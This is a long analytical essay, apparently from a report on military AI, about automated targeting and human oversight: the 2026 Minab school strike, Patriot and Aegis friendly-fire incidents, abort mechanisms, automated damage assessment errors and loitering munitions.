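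This is the best argument for automation in the target step, because it uses the machine's speed to find reasons for doubt as well as targets. But the checking program, like a second sensor, adds little unless its evidence or weaknesses differ from those of the program that made the recommendation. Someone also has to read the objections, and the essay concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

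Commanders decide how to use the time that automation saves. If software cuts the preparation of a target file from two hours to ten minutes, they could spend the other 110 minutes on review or process twelve times as many targets. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. The same software can move from supporting to controlling if commanders raise the number of targets until nobody can check them.

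### Second reviewers, delays and planted errors

A second reviewer is much more useful if they have access to different evidence and don't know what the first one decided. If two reviewers each independently catch 80 per cent of errors, 100 wrong nominations fall to 20 after the first review and 4 after the second. But suppose 60 of those errors result from a report that is missing from the file both reviewers use. Neither can detect those 60, so even if each catches 80 per cent of the other 40, about 62 errors remain.

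Forced delays give people time to review a strike but let some targets escape. A real launcher could get away during a ten-minute wait, though a weapons store would still be there. Armed forces could therefore require longer reviews for buildings, and allow exceptions only when waiting would put someone in immediate danger. The officer also needs a task during the delay, such as watching the original video, or they may just wait for the button to become active.

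Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced excessive trust in AI advice about healthy meals. In their own experiments, though, participants committed to an answer before hearing the robot's, and most changed it when the robot's was different. Deciding first may help people notice that the machine's answer differs from theirs, but they need evidence to judge which is right.

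Showing people how uncertain the software's output is can help if they know how to use that information, as the West Point cadets' response to the adviser's testing suggests. As with detectors, the software's accuracy in similar conditions is a better guide than its confidence score. Kahn and colleagues say the most effective designs make people verify the output for themselves, and simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

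The order of a list can also affect how long people spend on each item. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a study in which fingerprint examiners received computer search results without knowing that the order was random. They spent more time on whichever print was at the top. If the same happens with targets, officers will look hardest at the ones the software ranks first and may miss mistakes further down. Reviewers who only need to judge whether each target is valid could see the files unranked.

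Supervisors could test whether any of these measures worked by adding files they know to be wrong, such as a tanker labelled as a launcher, and counting how many the reviewers reject. Some of these files should contain visible errors, and others should lack an important report. The system would have to keep all of them from reaching any weapon.

The test needs enough files to be informative. A reviewer who catches 9 out of 10 planted errors might have a true catch rate between about 56 per cent and almost 100. Catching 45 out of 50 narrows the range to between 78 and 97 per cent. Fifty extra files would add 5 per cent to the work of reviewing 1,000 targets. They would also regularly give officers a reason to say no, which could be valuable in a headquarters where refusals are rare. If the catch rate fell as the number of nominations rose, the commander would know how many targets the staff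 could properly check in a day, and could make that the daily limit.

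## Why was a school in Minab struck?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American forces struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry say the main American targeting database still listed the building as a military facility, although it had been a school for about ten years.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had not released the inquiry's findings by 26 November. Most of what the public knows about the American side comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN and other news organisations, and some of those officials may have reasons to shift the blame.

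The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In June President Trump said "I don't think it was us", according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, but the evidence contradicts him. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk, a missile Iran doesn't possess. NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

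Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Iranian state media had earlier reported 168 dead. The Associated Press also gives a total of 168, but CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) gives 168 children and 14 adults. The Airwars count has the best support, because its researchers looked for independent sources for each name.

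### A naval base that became a school

The school was a deliberate target, meaning one planned in advance, and the find step had taken place years earlier. Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the American military's target records, labelled the building a military target when it belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base in one compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

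Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, told Congress that the school lay on an active IRGC missile base, according to Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*. The base next door was a military target, but its presence did not make the school a military target too.

In the fix step, the building's position was apparently correct but its identity was wrong. Early reports left room for another explanation. According to Crooks and Liars (2026), a political blog, one person told The Washington Post that the target list described the building as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot nearby and didn't know whether the missiles had hit the wrong building. Officials who later described the inquiry spoke of a wrong label rather than a missile that missed its target.

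A building's use can change, so somebody has to keep checking that it is still labelled correctly. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't connected to MIDB, the 1980s database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the entry. Bloomberg reported this in June 2026 in *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, published by the Los Angeles Times.

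The New York Times reported that targeting staff had used images that were seven years old. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that these images did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the wall and the playground, so either the images were older than reported or whoever examined them missed these features.

Updating such records takes a lot of work. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American staff needed more than a year to update the records on critical targets there. MARS, the more automated database that is meant to replace MIDB, is years behind schedule.

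Checking the school against the no-strike list would probably not have helped. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian protection at the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date. Under American targeting doctrine, MIDB is the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, so one outdated record could put a school on a target list and keep it off the no-strike list. The school in Minab may not have been on the no-strike list at all, whereas the hospital in Kunduz was listed and staff failed to notice the match.

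### A thousand targets in a hurry

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault. The fullest account of what followed is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), another Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times. Officials involved in the inquiry said the demand left less time to finalise targets. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but with Maven they now did much of this work in several minutes.

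Three sources told CNN that the military's target-development platform had issued alerts that some Iranian records were old and needed checking, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the school strike, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

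*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first. This order is sensible for finding targets, since a launcher's position may be useless after an hour, but less so for protecting civilians. A fixed site that nobody has checked for ten years may have changed use in that time.

Commanders could also have ordered target vetting, an optional review in which officials look at new images and at disagreements about what a site is. One former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this review before the first day of a campaign. Central Command vetted targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it began this particular review, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

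Central Command's civilian-harm team might also have caught the error. The Pentagon had built up such teams after the 2021 Kabul strike, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of them, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from the team reviewed the school site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine but weren't mandatory. They include mapping the civilians around a target, including who uses the place now, so a review might have raised doubts that a check of the old file would not. The officials couldn't say whether it would have been enough.

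Delaying the strike by a day or a week would have reduced the surprise somewhat, but the building would still have been there. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from acting quickly in combat, especially when a country starts the operation by choice.

### Did the software nominate the school?

According to Bloomberg's sources, the school site was entered into Maven with its old military label, along with other potential targets, and "ultimately emerged" as one of those recommended for the first day. The site was therefore already a candidate when Maven processed it, and the false label was years older than the war. Nothing in this account suggests that an image detector misidentified the school as a naval base.

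The account doesn't establish whether Maven's ranking or staff using Maven put the school on the first day's list. The IRGC's naval forces were a high priority for Central Command, so a site with that label would probably have ranked high with or without software. The ranking still mattered, because a lower place on the list would have given analysts more time to check the record. The Decoder reports that Maven, using Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but it doesn't say that the school was one of them.

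According to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's findings, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the proposal, and confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. Each reviewer could refuse the strike but apparently saw little reason in the file to do so.

### The morning of the strike

Saturday is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and teachers in Minab phoned parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that schools were closing. The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but a teacher who was in the schoolyard told an interviewer that the first missile hit around 11:16.

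Bloomberg's sources say two Tomahawks struck the building and its grounds. The teacher recalled less than a minute between the explosions, and a pupil recalled a few seconds, but Yeniçağ reports 40 minutes. If the survivors are right, nobody had time to stop the second missile after the first exploded.

A Tomahawk has no pilot who could see children in a playground and call off the strike, so the last good chance to stop it was probably before launch. The estimate of civilian harm would not have helped much either, because planners who believed the building was a naval facility had no reason to count pupils.

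Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, officials told Bloomberg. The first two stages of the damage assessment were complete within a week and also indicated U.S. responsibility, according to CNN. The third stage, in which DIA analysts usually examine all the available intelligence, had not begun by early July. A U.S. official told CNN that the separate inquiry was meant to replace it. One of CNN's sources disagreed and said both could have proceeded at the same time.

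CNN's sources also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry's interviews revealed, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. The investigators submitted their findings in April. The U.S. official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed more examination. In October, officials were planning to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had acknowledged its mistake in the Kabul strike in less than a month.

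A United Nations fact-finding mission reported first, in September. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission considered the strike a probable war crime and also examined an American attack the same day that scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd and killed 22 people, according to the Hindustan Times.

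### Old data or too much trust in Maven?

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign thought human analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database. Albergotti adds that AI would be unlikely to make this error. Officials quoted by The New York Times (2026) also thought human error was the likely cause.

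By September, officials involved in the inquiry had told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven. The staff had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it's unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

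These accounts conflict less than they seem to because they address different questions. The former officials explained where the false label came from, the investigators explained why nobody caught it later, and Palantir described what it had agreed to provide. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but that staff often come to understand such tools differently from what the contracts say. In the Minab strike, some staff may have relied on a program for a check it was never designed to make.

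The investigators' account is harder to reconcile with CNN's. If one system displayed alerts about old records, staff shouldn't have needed Maven to find those records. Perhaps the people who relied on Maven never saw the alerts, or the commanders who overrode the alerts assumed that a later check would catch any mistake. The unpublished report may settle this.

Albergotti claims that AI would probably have avoided the error. This is plausible for software that compares old and new images, which the military had. But his sources said reviewers normally requested a comparison only after noticing something odd, and a reviewer with an outdated file had little reason to request one.

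### What would have stopped it?

| Step | Check that could have stopped the strike | What the check required |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Suspend a military label that nobody has confirmed for several years | A simple date rule |
| Fix | Compare the site with recent images and public maps | Software to search and a person to judge |
| Track | Copy the analyst's 2019 note into MIDB | A link between two databases |
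| Target | Block approval until someone resolves every warning | A program that can't be overridden casually, and commanders who accept delay |
| Engage | Look at a current image before launch | A recent image and a few minutes of a person's time |
| Assess | Warn other planners about the error | Commanders willing to share it (too late for this school) |

Less automation would not have been enough by itself to prevent the strike. Staff reviewed the building several times in the years before the war, when nobody was rushing to finish a list of 1,000 targets, and left its label unchanged. A slower process in February would have helped only if people had used the extra time to look at new evidence. They might have done so, since commanders reportedly dismissed the alerts to save time.

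Comparing targets with public maps is the most promising use of more automation. The school had a website and years of online activity, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Albergotti notes that it also appeared in Iranian business listings. The comparison uses evidence that the target's file doesn't contain, unlike a second review of that file.

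Suppose ten of 1,000 target files describe places that have become civilian. A program flags nine of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50. Staff would then have 59 files to examine. At two hours each, that would take about 15 eight-hour shifts, compared with 250 to examine all 1,000 files as closely. Most of the flags would be wrong, but each wrong flag would take only two hours to check and would delay an attack on a building that would still be there afterwards.

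An alert based only on a record's age is much less useful than one that identifies a possible school. Much of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than ten years old, so an age alert would flag a large share of the list without showing which site had become a school. A commander in a hurry can dismiss hundreds of identical warnings more easily than one labeled "possible primary school" with a photograph.

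Public maps can also be out of date, and an enemy could label a command post as a school. The program should therefore hold the file for a person to examine rather than clear or cancel the target on its own. That person would need the authority to keep the strike on hold, or the new warning could be as ineffective as the earlier ones.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify that target. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. Larry Lewis, a former U.S. government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely get such features because they rarely ask for them.

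## What happens when machines open fire and judge the result?

The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab flew to a target that people had approved. Some air defences can fire without anyone approving the particular target, and navies have used them for more than forty years. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that first went to sea in 1980, is a ship's last defence against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun can search for a target, track it, fire at it and check whether it is destroyed, without human help.

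Navies accepted this because the job is limited. A missile that close leaves almost no time for a decision, few harmless objects fly at a warship so fast, and the gun can hit only what comes near the ship. It can also fire for only about 20 seconds before its 1,550 rounds run out, at 4,500 rounds a minute. When the Navy extended Phalanx to small boats, helicopters and small aircraft, which look much more like civilian traffic, it put a person in the loop for those targets.

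Other systems cover far more airspace. Crews can set Aegis, the combat system aboard the Vincennes, to fire automatically, but its missiles reach into airspace that airliners use. Patriot, the U.S. Army's land-based system, needs an operator's approval to fire in its semi-automatic mode, but in its automatic mode it fires unless the operator intervenes.

Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less human control* examines 28 air defence systems and cites an estimate that 89 states operate such systems. Bode (2021) argues that decades of using these systems have gradually weakened human control over specific decisions to fire.

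### Eighteen seconds to object

Suppose a missile flies at 700 metres a second and a ship's radar detects it 20 kilometres away. It will arrive in just under 29 seconds. If the system takes 10 seconds to classify the object as a missile, the supervisor has less than 19 seconds left to stop the ship from firing.

Even that is an overestimate, because the ship has to fire before the missile arrives. If the last useful moment is when the missile is 5 kilometres away, the supervisor has about 11 seconds. Detecting the missile at 40 kilometres instead of 20 would add almost 29 seconds, while halving the classification time would add only five. But a low-flying missile stays hidden below the horizon until it is close, so a more powerful radar may not help.

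In those seconds the supervisor has to notice the warning, doubt it, find other evidence and press a button. Finding evidence usually means asking someone else, which could easily take longer than 18 seconds. Most supervisors will therefore do nothing. A ship that needs a person's approval to fire (a human in the loop) will then let a real missile through, while a ship that fires unless a person stops it (a human on the loop) will fire even if the object is an airliner.

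War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives ship self-defence as a case where a system can work better without a human in the loop. That is hard to dispute when a fast missile is close to a warship, but the argument is weaker for a system that shares its airspace with thousands of friendly aircraft, as Patriot did in 2003.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the Patriot missile system's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence of the 1970s against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot watches lower and much busier airspace. John Hawley, a psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system for more than 35 years, writes that the army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting a ballistic missile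 was too fast and complex for an operator to control directly. The army became very confident in the system after the war, then reduced its crews' training and experience.

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew members. The British inquiry, reported in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, because the aircraft's descent fitted the criteria in the computer. Those criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

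The Tornado's transponder should have identified the aircraft as friendly by answering Patriot's coded query, but it didn't reply. Its power supply had probably failed without warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler query that all coalition aircraft used. The missing codes may have made little difference to this aircraft, because a transponder without power probably wouldn't have answered that query either.

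The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and the rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

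Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything else in the air, according to a U.S. Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan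 White, was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004), and died instantly.

Commanders had meant the standby rule to put a person back in the loop. But the safeguard worked only if that person knew which mode the batteries were in, and the tactical director either didn't know or had forgotten. An army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight, which Patriot operators can do. Hawley thought this unfair because the crew had done what the army trained them to do, and he doubted they knew they had fired at an aircraft.

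The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, identified three main shortfalls:

- The coded identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and nobody had fixed it.
- Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft didn't share their information well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's procedures were largely automatic. They suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq's airspace was full of friendly aircraft.

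The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Counting the two aircraft, nine of Patriot's 11 engagements (82 per cent) were against real missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. These rare errors still made up two of the 11 engagements because missiles were so rare compared with friendly flights, the same low base rate problem as with the launchers on a public road.

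The low base rate also makes a silent transponder poor evidence of an enemy. The board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1. If transponders fail on 1 per cent of friendly flights, there are 40 silent friendly aircraft for every missile. If one in 20 of those also flies like a missile at some point, the system will report two false missiles for every real one.

The board recommended giving operators more control. The air force, which had overall authority over Patriot units, went further and barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done.

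The army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially in situations crews hadn't practised. He supports automatic fire against a large missile attack, which would overwhelm human operators. But he complains that the official requirement for "positive human control" can mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

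People also shoot down friendly aircraft when firing manually. In March 2026 the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 hit three American F-15s by mistake, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*. All the crews survived. Returning to manual control would therefore not have ended such accidents, though it might have given the Tornado time to change course in 2003.

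### Stopping an attack that has begun

An operator who misses the chance to prevent a launch may still be able to stop the weapon in flight. Designers can also build in limits that work without an operator.

| Method | How it ends the attack | If communications fail | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort link | A person sends a signal that diverts or destroys the weapon | The signal never arrives | A mistake that nobody notices in time |
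| Time limit | An onboard clock ends the attack after a set period | It still works | A mistake before time runs out |
| Geographic limit | Onboard navigation keeps the weapon inside a boundary | It still works if the position reading is right | A mistake inside the boundary |
| Self-destruction | The weapon blows up after a miss or at a set time | It still works if the trigger is on board | Harm from debris, or a trigger that fails |

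Designers can make an abort link safer by having the weapon break off whenever it loses contact. The enemy could then stop every attack by jamming the radio, which gives armed forces a strong reason to let the weapon continue without contact, when nobody can stop it. Time and geographic limits avoid this choice because they don't depend on the radio, although an enemy who fakes satellite navigation signals can shift a geographic boundary.

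Halving an armed boat's time limit cuts the area it can reach to a quarter, and with it the number of civilian boats that could be in danger. At 20 metres a second, the boat can travel 12 kilometres in ten minutes and reach any point in an area of about 450 square kilometres. In five minutes, it can travel 6 kilometres and reach any point in about 113 square kilometres.

An abort link also works only if someone orders the abort. On 22 December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, a cruiser with the Aegis system, fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen. The captain, who had poor information, decided to fire.

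The first jet's crew ejected and survived, and the second missile missed by one or two plane lengths. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the two launches came within about a minute, and that a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off the attack, and by then both missiles had finished their flights.

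The Gettysburg's identification equipment had been failing, as the Tornado's had in 2003, and the sailors on duty didn't know it wasn't working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A warning that the equipment was broken might have helped the pilots more than a faster abort, because it would have given the captain a reason to doubt the identification before firing.

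On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing one of the U.S. Navy's drone boats out of a harbour on the California coast when the drone boat's engine started. The drone boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that the Navy blamed an "inadvertent command" but didn't tell the publication whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. Hehir writes that the drone boat was out of control for only three minutes.

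In another test weeks later, one drone boat stalled and a second ran into it. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the separate software controlling them. Neither accident involved a weapon. In the harbour accident, the boat received a command that nobody meant to send, so a rule that stops the boat when it loses contact might not have helped. A geographic limit wouldn't have helped either, because the boat was where the Navy wanted it. A physical lock on the engine during towing might have helped.

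Stopping isn't always safe. In August 2024 a motorboat travelling at about 20 knots hit a research drone boat that was holding its position on Lake Erie, and the motorboat's operator suffered minor injuries. Investigators found that nobody had adequately monitored the drone boat, which was hard to see in the waves, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*. An armed boat that stops when it loses contact could create the same hazard while carrying explosives.

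### How software compares before and after

Phalanx's assessment checks whether the object is still approaching. The gun's computer uses the result to determine whether to keep firing. The result doesn't show what the object was, so shooting down a friendly aircraft would count as a success.

Assessing an attack on a building takes more work. A program lines up a satellite image from before the strike with one from after it, finds the building's outline in the earlier image and looks for changes. It estimates a probability for each level of damage, from none to destroyed, and reports the most likely level. Engineers train it on pairs of images in which people have graded the damage.

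Most published research on automated damage assessment uses images of natural disasters, so its error rates may not apply to military software. But it has found one weakness that would matter a great deal after a missile strike. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested nine programs in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* and found that they judge a building partly by its neighbours. Earthquakes and storms usually damage whole streets, so a program can score well by assuming that each building is in the same state as those around it.

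All nine programs missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among intact ones, a pattern that precise strikes often leave. Guo and colleagues also placed unaltered images of intact buildings in damaged surroundings. Excluding floods, the programs classified 73 to 87 per cent of these buildings as damaged.

Overall scores barely reflect the errors caused by a building's surroundings, because only 3.6 per cent of the test buildings clearly differed from their neighbours. Guo and colleagues built an addition that gives more weight to the building itself. It cut the number of intact buildings wrongly called damaged for this reason by 40 to 69 per cent, but many of these errors remained.

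Training images are also an uncertain guide to damage. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared damage grades for 15,814 buildings after three American hurricanes. Grades from satellite and drone images disagreed for 29 per cent of the buildings, and the satellite grades showed less damage. Drones record much finer detail, but nobody had checked either set of grades against inspections on the ground, so the drone grades aren't proven right. The same was true of all 11 training datasets that Manzini and colleagues found.

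*DamageCAT* (2025) criticises damage grades such as "low" and "high" for revealing little about the type of damage. Even when the grade is correct, a building with a ruined roof may still have a working command post in its basement.

A closer camera can help assess physical damage. In a July 2026 exercise, the U.S. Navy used one drone boat to film another blowing a hole in an old warship, followed by a series of missile strikes, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). The ship was empty, so the Navy did not have to determine who was aboard.

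Comparing roofs before and after a strike cannot show how many people are under the rubble or who they were. A program that measured only the damage to the school in Minab could have been accurate and still left the building labeled a "military facility". Military records should therefore distinguish between "no civilians killed" and "nobody has checked". If software fills an empty casualty field with a zero, a commander may think no civilians were killed.

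### When a wrong result leads to another strike

Suppose 100 missiles each destroy one building and leave the rest of the street standing. If the software misses 40 per cent of the destroyed buildings, planners receive a list of 40 ruins to attack again. By then neighbours and rescue workers may be digging there for survivors. The original estimate of civilian harm wouldn't include them, because they arrived after the first strike.

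The software may also make the opposite error and report that a missile destroyed an air-defence site in a heavily damaged district when it actually missed. Commanders may then send aircraft past the site. Both errors are easier to catch if someone looks at a new image of the target before acting on the software's assessment. Before a second strike, that person should also look for people who weren't there earlier.

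After Hurricane Laura struck Louisiana in 2020, repairable houses were demolished because people misjudged the damage in drone images, according to a National Academies study that Manzini and colleagues cite. The agencies involved then rejected remote inspections for future disasters. They could do so because inspectors could visit the houses, whereas militaries can rarely inspect targets in person behind enemy lines.

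A mistake can also spread to future targets through training data. Suppose a detector reports 100 missile launchers, but ten are fuel tankers, and missiles destroy all 100 vehicles. The damage software correctly reports 100 vehicles destroyed, but the military's records list them all as launchers. If engineers train the next detector on those records, the ten mislabeled tankers will make it more likely to report similar tankers as launchers.

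If the engineers also use the records to test the old detector, it will appear to have been right every time, although its precision was 90 per cent. The records won't include the launchers it missed, because nobody attacked them. More strikes would add data without revealing the detector's false detections or its misses.

To prevent this, the military could record the damage and the target's identity separately, and confirm the identity only with evidence that didn't come from the original detection. Wreckage, intercepted messages or a visit to the site might provide it. Engineers would leave unconfirmed vehicles out of the training data, even if that excluded most strikes.

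## How do loitering munitions change search and target selection?

A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that flies out to an area, circles in search of targets, and dives on one when its operator or software finds it. Phalanx and Patriot, by contrast, engage objects that come within their range.

With a conventional missile, people choose the target before launch. Before a crew can fire at a mobile missile launcher, for example, somebody must have found it, identified it and approved the attack. With a loitering munition, the crew can launch knowing only that a launcher is probably somewhere in a valley. The find, fix and track steps then take place while the munition is in the air. Homing missiles also search for their targets, but only briefly and within a small space. Bode and Watts (2023) explain in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that operators can anticipate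 the broad category of target, such as tanks or radars, but may not know when or where the attack will happen.

Launching early can improve human control. An operator with a working video link can watch a suspicious vehicle for several minutes while the munition circles, and call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside it. Control weakens when the approval also comes early, because the commander then approves a type of object and an area, and nobody approves the particular vehicle that the munition hits.

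### Three ways to select a target

| Type of control | Who selects the object | Last chance for a person to stop the attack | If jamming cuts the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator-guided throughout | A person, who also directs the final dive | Just before impact | The attack usually fails |
| Operator-selected, with automatic final approach | A person, who marks the object on a screen | When marking the object, or later if the link holds | The munition continues towards the marked object |
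| Self-selecting within a target class | Software, which searches for objects such as radars or trucks | At launch, or later if the link holds and someone is watching | The munition can keep searching and attack |

These types differ most in how much time can pass between a person's last decision and the explosion. If a pilot marks a truck from 500 metres away and the drone flies at 25 metres a second, it arrives 20 seconds later. A child could run into the road in that time, but the pilot has at least seen the truck and the street around it. With a self-selecting munition, the gap can last hours, and the person who made the last decision may never have seen the target.

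One munition can often work in more than one of these ways. RBC-Ukraine reports that a guidance module Ukrainian forces fit to small drones has one mode for manual tracking and two for automatic targeting. An observer on the ground can't tell which mode a drone was in when it struck.

### From Harpy to Kargu-2

The oldest well-known example is the Harpy, which Israel developed in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars. Before launch, its operators set a search area and the radio frequencies of the radars they want to hit. The Harpy can stay in the air for nine hours. If a radar transmits on a matching frequency, the Harpy homes in on the signal and dives. If the radar switches off, the Harpy breaks off the attack and goes back to circling.

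ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on testing military AI, lists Harpy-type munitions among the weapons that can select and attack targets without a person firing each shot. Bode and Watts could not verify whether any armed force has used the Harpy that way in combat. The Harpy targets air-defence radars, which is relatively safe because few civilian objects transmit similar signals. But the original Harpy has no camera, and a radar's signal does not show who is nearby.

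The Harop, which the same company unveiled in 2009, added a camera and a two-way link. Its operator can set the search area, redirect the munition in flight, inspect the target before approving the attack, and abort the dive.

Later designs, such as the American Switchblade 300, were small enough for a soldier to carry in their launch tubes. The Switchblade's operator marks a target on the video, and the munition follows the target even if it moves. An official at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, has said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today".

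Russia has used its Lancet munitions against Ukrainian guns and vehicles since 2022. Typically, a separate drone finds the target and an operator watches the Lancet's video. The Turkish company STM makes the Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram drone with four rotors that can fly for 30 minutes. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 types of loitering munition in 2023 and found references to AI for only the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2.

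All 24 munitions could navigate at least partly on their own, and manufacturers advertised most of them as needing a person's approval to attack. At least eight appeared to have software for recognising targets or other objects, and 14 could carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people. The ability to attack people matters because a person's shape on a camera is very poor evidence that they are a fighter, whereas a radar's signal is good evidence that it is a military object.

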